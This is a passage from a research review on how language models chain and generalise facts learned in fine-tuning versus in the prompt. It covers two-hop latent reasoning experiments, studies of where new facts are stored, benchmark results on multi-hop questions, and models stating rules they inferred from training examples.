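These are OO questions, in the terms used for networks trained from scratch, and ordinary transformers also fail them. The training conditions did not favour chaining either. The text contained one chained fact for every two single facts, a ratio φ of 0.5, at which chaining saves no storage over memorising. The open models were also trained on the text only once, without weight decay. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio may have been too low, but note that ordinary pretraining text may not have a higher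 one.

They also trained Llama's lower layers on the marriages and higher layers on the birthplaces, because a transformer can't use Hay's birthplace if it recalls that fact in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage. The probability of the right city stayed close to chance. In another attempt, they rewarded the model for representing Hay in layer 10 when it read "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for the training questions, but not for new ones.

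Balesni and colleagues suspect that the bridge entity takes two forms. Learning about Russ's marriage teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an answer, while learning about Hay's birthplace teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. Fu and colleagues measured such a mismatch in small looped networks and fixed it by mixing in the entity's word embedding.

### One invented fact and one known fact

The result changed when the model already knew one of the facts. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts linking fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions about the real things that named only the people, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. They used 17 sets of about 20 facts each.

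The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out its reasoning, well above chance. Since it knew only 65% of the real facts, it combined an invented fact with a real one in roughly three out of ten cases where it knew both.

Balesni and colleagues do not explain the difference between the two experiments, but their suspicion about the bridge entity may account for it. Pretraining text mentions Scala many times, both as an answer and as a subject, so the model may have learned to represent it the same way in both roles. Hay appears in only one fact as an answer and one as a subject.

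Llama could also answer some two-hop questions about two invented facts when both facts always appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of chaining, because a model trained on text where "Showing" comes a sentence after "Russ" can learn to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ". When the researchers put facts about ten other couples between the two sentences, accuracy fell back to chance.

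### Where the new fact is stored

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied how a pretrained model uses a new fact as either the first or second fact in a two-fact chain. In the dataset where the new fact comes first, the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and has to say what language people in his city speak. In the dataset where it comes second, the model learns that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and has to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

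In the open model OLMo-7b, the correct answer ranked higher among the possible answers on both datasets, although the improvement depended on the learning rate. Success when the new fact came second in the chain is notable, because ordinary transformers trained from scratch fail when the second fact is out of distribution.

To find out how the model does this, Feng and colleagues looked for components with three roles, where a component is one attention head or MLP at one layer and word position. Informative components store the new fact, upstream components prepare the query that retrieves it, and downstream components turn the retrieved fact into the answer. For the question about John Doe's language, a downstream component would turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese".

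The scores for the first and last of these roles come from swapping parts of the model before and after fine-tuning. Let R be the log-probability of the right answer in the original model, W_C the original weights of a component C and W′_C its fine-tuned weights. Then

informative score = R[W_C ← W′_C] − R

downstream score = R[y_C ← f_C(z′_C, W_C)] − R

The arrow means replacing one quantity with another. The informative score is the gain from giving the original model only this component's new weights. The downstream score is the gain when the component keeps its old weights but receives z′_C, the input it would get if all earlier layers had been fine-tuned, and passes on its output y_C. A gain shows that the component could already process this kind of information before it learned about John Doe. The upstream score measures how much more the component matters once the later layers have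 their new weights. In practice, the researchers used linear approximations of all three scores.

When the new fact came first, the informative components were MLPs in the early and middle layers at John Doe's name, and the downstream components were in late layers at the last word of the question. When the new fact came second, the upstream components were in the early and middle layers at the temple's name, and late MLPs at the last word stored the new fact. Both patterns are consistent with the model recalling the two facts one after the other.

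Training on a single sentence about John Doe therefore changes both early and late layers, and each change supports a different kind of conclusion. When the researchers fine-tuned only the early layers, the model could use a new fact as the first step in its reasoning but not as the second. Fine-tuning only the late layers had the opposite effect. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, which copies selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original, also found two routes to a new fact, one used while the model reads the entity's name and the other at the last word before the answer. Sometimes either route was enough, but in other cases the model needed both.

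### Facts before their implications

Feng and colleagues also proposed how a model acquires the downstream components. If a model has learned that Ann lives in Tokyo and is then taught that people in her city speak Japanese, it can predict "Japanese" better by learning to convert the stored city into a language. The same conversion will then work for anyone else. If the sentence about the language comes first, the model has no stored city to convert and can only memorise the sentence.

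Researchers continued a model's pretraining on new data in different orders. When all the facts came after their implications, the model failed to draw the same kind of conclusion about new people. The researchers also calculated the weight change from learning the implications and added it to another copy of the model, which then drew conclusions that followed the transplanted pattern but were false in the real world. Both effects appeared in OLMo-7b, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B.

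Instances of a rule in a text may therefore not be enough for a model to learn the rule. The order of the premise and the conclusion can also matter, and the experiments on networks trained from scratch mostly did not vary that order.

### Chains of known facts in current models

The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones do much better on chains of facts they learned in pretraining. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tests models on questions they must answer immediately, such as which element's atomic number equals Colorado's number of seats in the House of Representatives. Guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

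| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On chains of four facts, every model scored at or near chance. The scores for Claude and Gemini come from prompts that included a count from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. This gave the models more positions at which to compute, and raised Gemini's score on chains of three facts from 18% to 34%. Gemini's scores are less certain because its reasoning mode cannot be turned off and Greenblatt had to work around it.

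Greenblatt also asked models to add up several recalled numbers, such as a person's age at death and the number of crusades. The models did better on sums of N facts than on chains of N facts. This agrees with the comparison experiments, where a network could look up both ages at the same time.

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could follow longer chains. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, ran 24 new prompts at least 20 times each on Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, telling both to answer immediately. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. One group of questions described a capital whose airport is named after an inventor, then asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Each version described the capital less directly than the last.

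| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal and had no error bars. A model may also sometimes skip steps, since facts such as Einstein, Ulm and the Danube surely appear together in many texts. But the drop from 62% to 20% when the question replaces "Ulm" with a description of it suggests that Astra did have to work out that step.

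Subramani suspects that Astra does well because it runs the same layers more than once, which would let it retrieve facts from early layers several times. Reusing layers helped with chaining in the small networks described earlier. However, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the reports about Astra's architecture as rumours.

A model can know every fact in a chain and still answer the full question incorrectly. *Omanic* (2026), a benchmark that also tests each step of its questions separately, found that models that had answered every step correctly were right only about 60% of the time when they had to answer the full question directly. Success on real facts also does not show that a current model would combine two invented facts it had learned separately, which Balesni and colleagues' models failed to do.

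### The same facts in the prompt

A model that cannot use a fact after being fine-tuned on it may use the same fact easily when it appears in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, a separate study from *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on a dataset or put all or a large part of the dataset into the prompt, then asked the same questions.

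They began with Berglund and colleagues' fictitious celebrities, asking for a name from a description when the training text had given the name first. They checked which of four possible names the model assigned the highest probability. With the facts in the prompt, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning on them, it was almost never right, although chance would be 25%. For every question, the fine-tuned model preferred names it had been trained to produce. Lin and colleagues' models had chosen well from four names, but their prompts listed the names, so the models could start recall from each one. Here the prompt did not list them.

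Lampinen and colleagues also tested deductions. They wrote 69 examples in invented words, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", and checked whether the model ranked the valid conclusion, "All troff are yomp", above five other statements. Fine-tuning the model on the examples gave results above chance, but putting them in the prompt worked much better. They suggest that the fine-tuned model may have got some answers right by associating words, which happens to give the right answer for some forms of argument.

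Their most realistic dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, arranged in a hierarchy and renamed with nonsense words. Dogs might be "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". A model that learned that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony had to conclude that gruds are rony. The wrong options used properties of other categories, so a model could not pass by recognising familiar words. Putting the text in the prompt again worked better for reversals and deductions. When the text gave only the larger category something belonged to, both methods did poorly.

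Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals in this dataset. The researchers point out that related facts may give the model another way to reach the answer. If the text says that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, a model can connect eagles to birds without reversing anything.

Models can also fail to combine facts that are given in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained models with eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text. Allen-Zhu then gave them the birth years of three people, told them which of the three shared a birth year with each of three others, and asked when one of those others was born. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Larger models can combine facts this way. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them, Claude Opus 4.5 made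 no mistakes on chains of two or three facts.

### Adding the model's own inferences

To improve fine-tuning, Lampinen and colleagues prompted a language model to write rephrasings and reversals of each training sentence. They also gave it the whole dataset and asked it to link each document to the others. They then added all of its output to the training text.

Fine-tuning on the enlarged text nearly matched the prompt on the celebrity reversals and did better than the prompt on many of the other tests. It also improved answers to rephrased questions about stated facts.

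The language model, however, drew these inferences while it could read the facts, not from its weights. The method works because it makes implied facts explicit before training, so the fine-tuned model learns many of them as ordinary sentences. For example, if the added text says that the director of a certain film is Daphne Barrington, the training data now states the reverse fact.

### Extending a pattern to new people

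The experiments described so far test conclusions that follow from a few stated facts. Models can also learn a pattern from several examples. Huang and colleagues taught models that some Paris residents write code in Java, and the models then predicted that Raul, another Paris resident, does too. The nuclear norm also explains this inference.

In a simplified version, Eve lives in Paris and the text gives her programming language. Let g be how strongly Raul's name supports Java. The table shows how strongly each name supports each answer.

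| | Eve | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| **Paris** | 1 | 1 |
| **Java** | 1 | g |

As with the identity bridge, the table has a smaller nuclear norm if g is 1 than if g is 0. Giving Raul the same language as Eve therefore lowers the norm, whether or not cities really affect programming languages.

Training favours a small nuclear norm because the network stores the table as the product of two sets of weights, as a transformer's attention does. If the network stored it as a single set, training would favour the smallest sum of squares, 3 + g², and leave g at zero. Huang and colleagues confirmed this difference in one-layer transformers, where the ordinary version inferred the missing answers but a version that merged the two sets of weights could not.

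Pretrained knowledge also affects which patterns a model extends. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, built new relations from relations that models already knew. For example, they assigned each continent a random animal and taught a model that the emblem of Paris in an invented novel is a crab. All European places got the crab, but the text never mentioned continents. They then asked the model for Munich's animal.

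They did this with 70 relations in 11 models. Before fine-tuning, they also measured how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer, such as "Europe", from the model's hidden state for the subject. Within each model, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy on the new subjects was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original relation, the number of answers and training subjects, and how common the subjects were in pretraining text.

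A model may therefore be able to state a fact but not build on it. The errors are consistent with this. For example, when a model wrongly gave Munich the zebra, which stood for Asia, Asia was more often among the probe's top answers for Munich than among the pretrained model's own top answers. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether changing how linearly a model stored a relation would change its generalisation.

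### Putting a rule into words

A model that gives Munich the crab has applied an unstated rule but may not be able to state it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this ability in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They fine-tuned the models on many separate examples, then asked for the underlying fact or rule. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning or seeing the examples in the prompt. The table shows GPT-3.5's results on the five tasks.

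| Task | What the training text gives | What it never states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances from "City 50337" to known cities | That City 50337 is Paris | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but a small shift towards the right bias |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a random name | The function's definition | Defined most simple functions, struggled with more complex ones |
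| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | The value of each variable | 80% probability on the right values |

A typical training example in the Locations task gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, which places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance narrows it down to at most two points, and a third usually determines the location. The researchers added noise to the distances and used only cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so that no nearby city would reveal its location. Each of the five hidden cities appeared in about 5,000 examples.

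The fine-tuned models could also use their conclusion to answer questions for which they first had to know which country a city was in. When asked what people eat in City 50337, they gave the correct food a probability of 57% on average, even though the other options came from neighbouring countries.

Some of the coins had a 70% chance of heads and others 80%. Telling the two kinds apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a model that favours the right bias must have combined evidence from many examples. For 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4, the researchers could tell from the model's probabilities which coin it had been trained on.

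In the Functions task, the models could also calculate the input from the output, although the text had always given the input first. The researchers suggest that the reversal curse does not apply because the model can use its general knowledge of how to invert functions. If it has learned that the function adds 14, it only has to subtract 14, whereas a marriage between two invented people has no formula to invert. The models were much weaker at combining functions, scoring only 6% above the baseline when applying one function after another and 20% above it when adding and subtracting functions.

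GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. Putting up to 200 examples in the prompt worked worse than fine-tuning, the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found. The tasks differ, since a model can reverse a statement from that one fact but needs many noisy examples to infer these rules. The fine-tuned models were also trained on far more examples, up to 32,000 in the Parity task. Treutlein and colleagues did not try to get the best results from the prompt and do not expect fine-tuning to work better in general.

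The results show that a language model can sometimes state a rule that no training sentence contains. But the models knew about Paris and about functions such as x + 14 from pretraining, so they only had to recognise which known rule fitted the examples rather than form a new one. The models also learned functions with unusual constants, such as x + 883, well, which partly addresses this limitation. Performance varied a lot between runs and with the wording of the question.

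Later studies found that models can also describe patterns in their own behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several of them. In one, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of insecure code, and it then generated the statement "The code I write is insecure". In another, a model that had learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act in other ways as if it were living in the nineteenth century, although its training examples would also fit a narrower rule about bird names.
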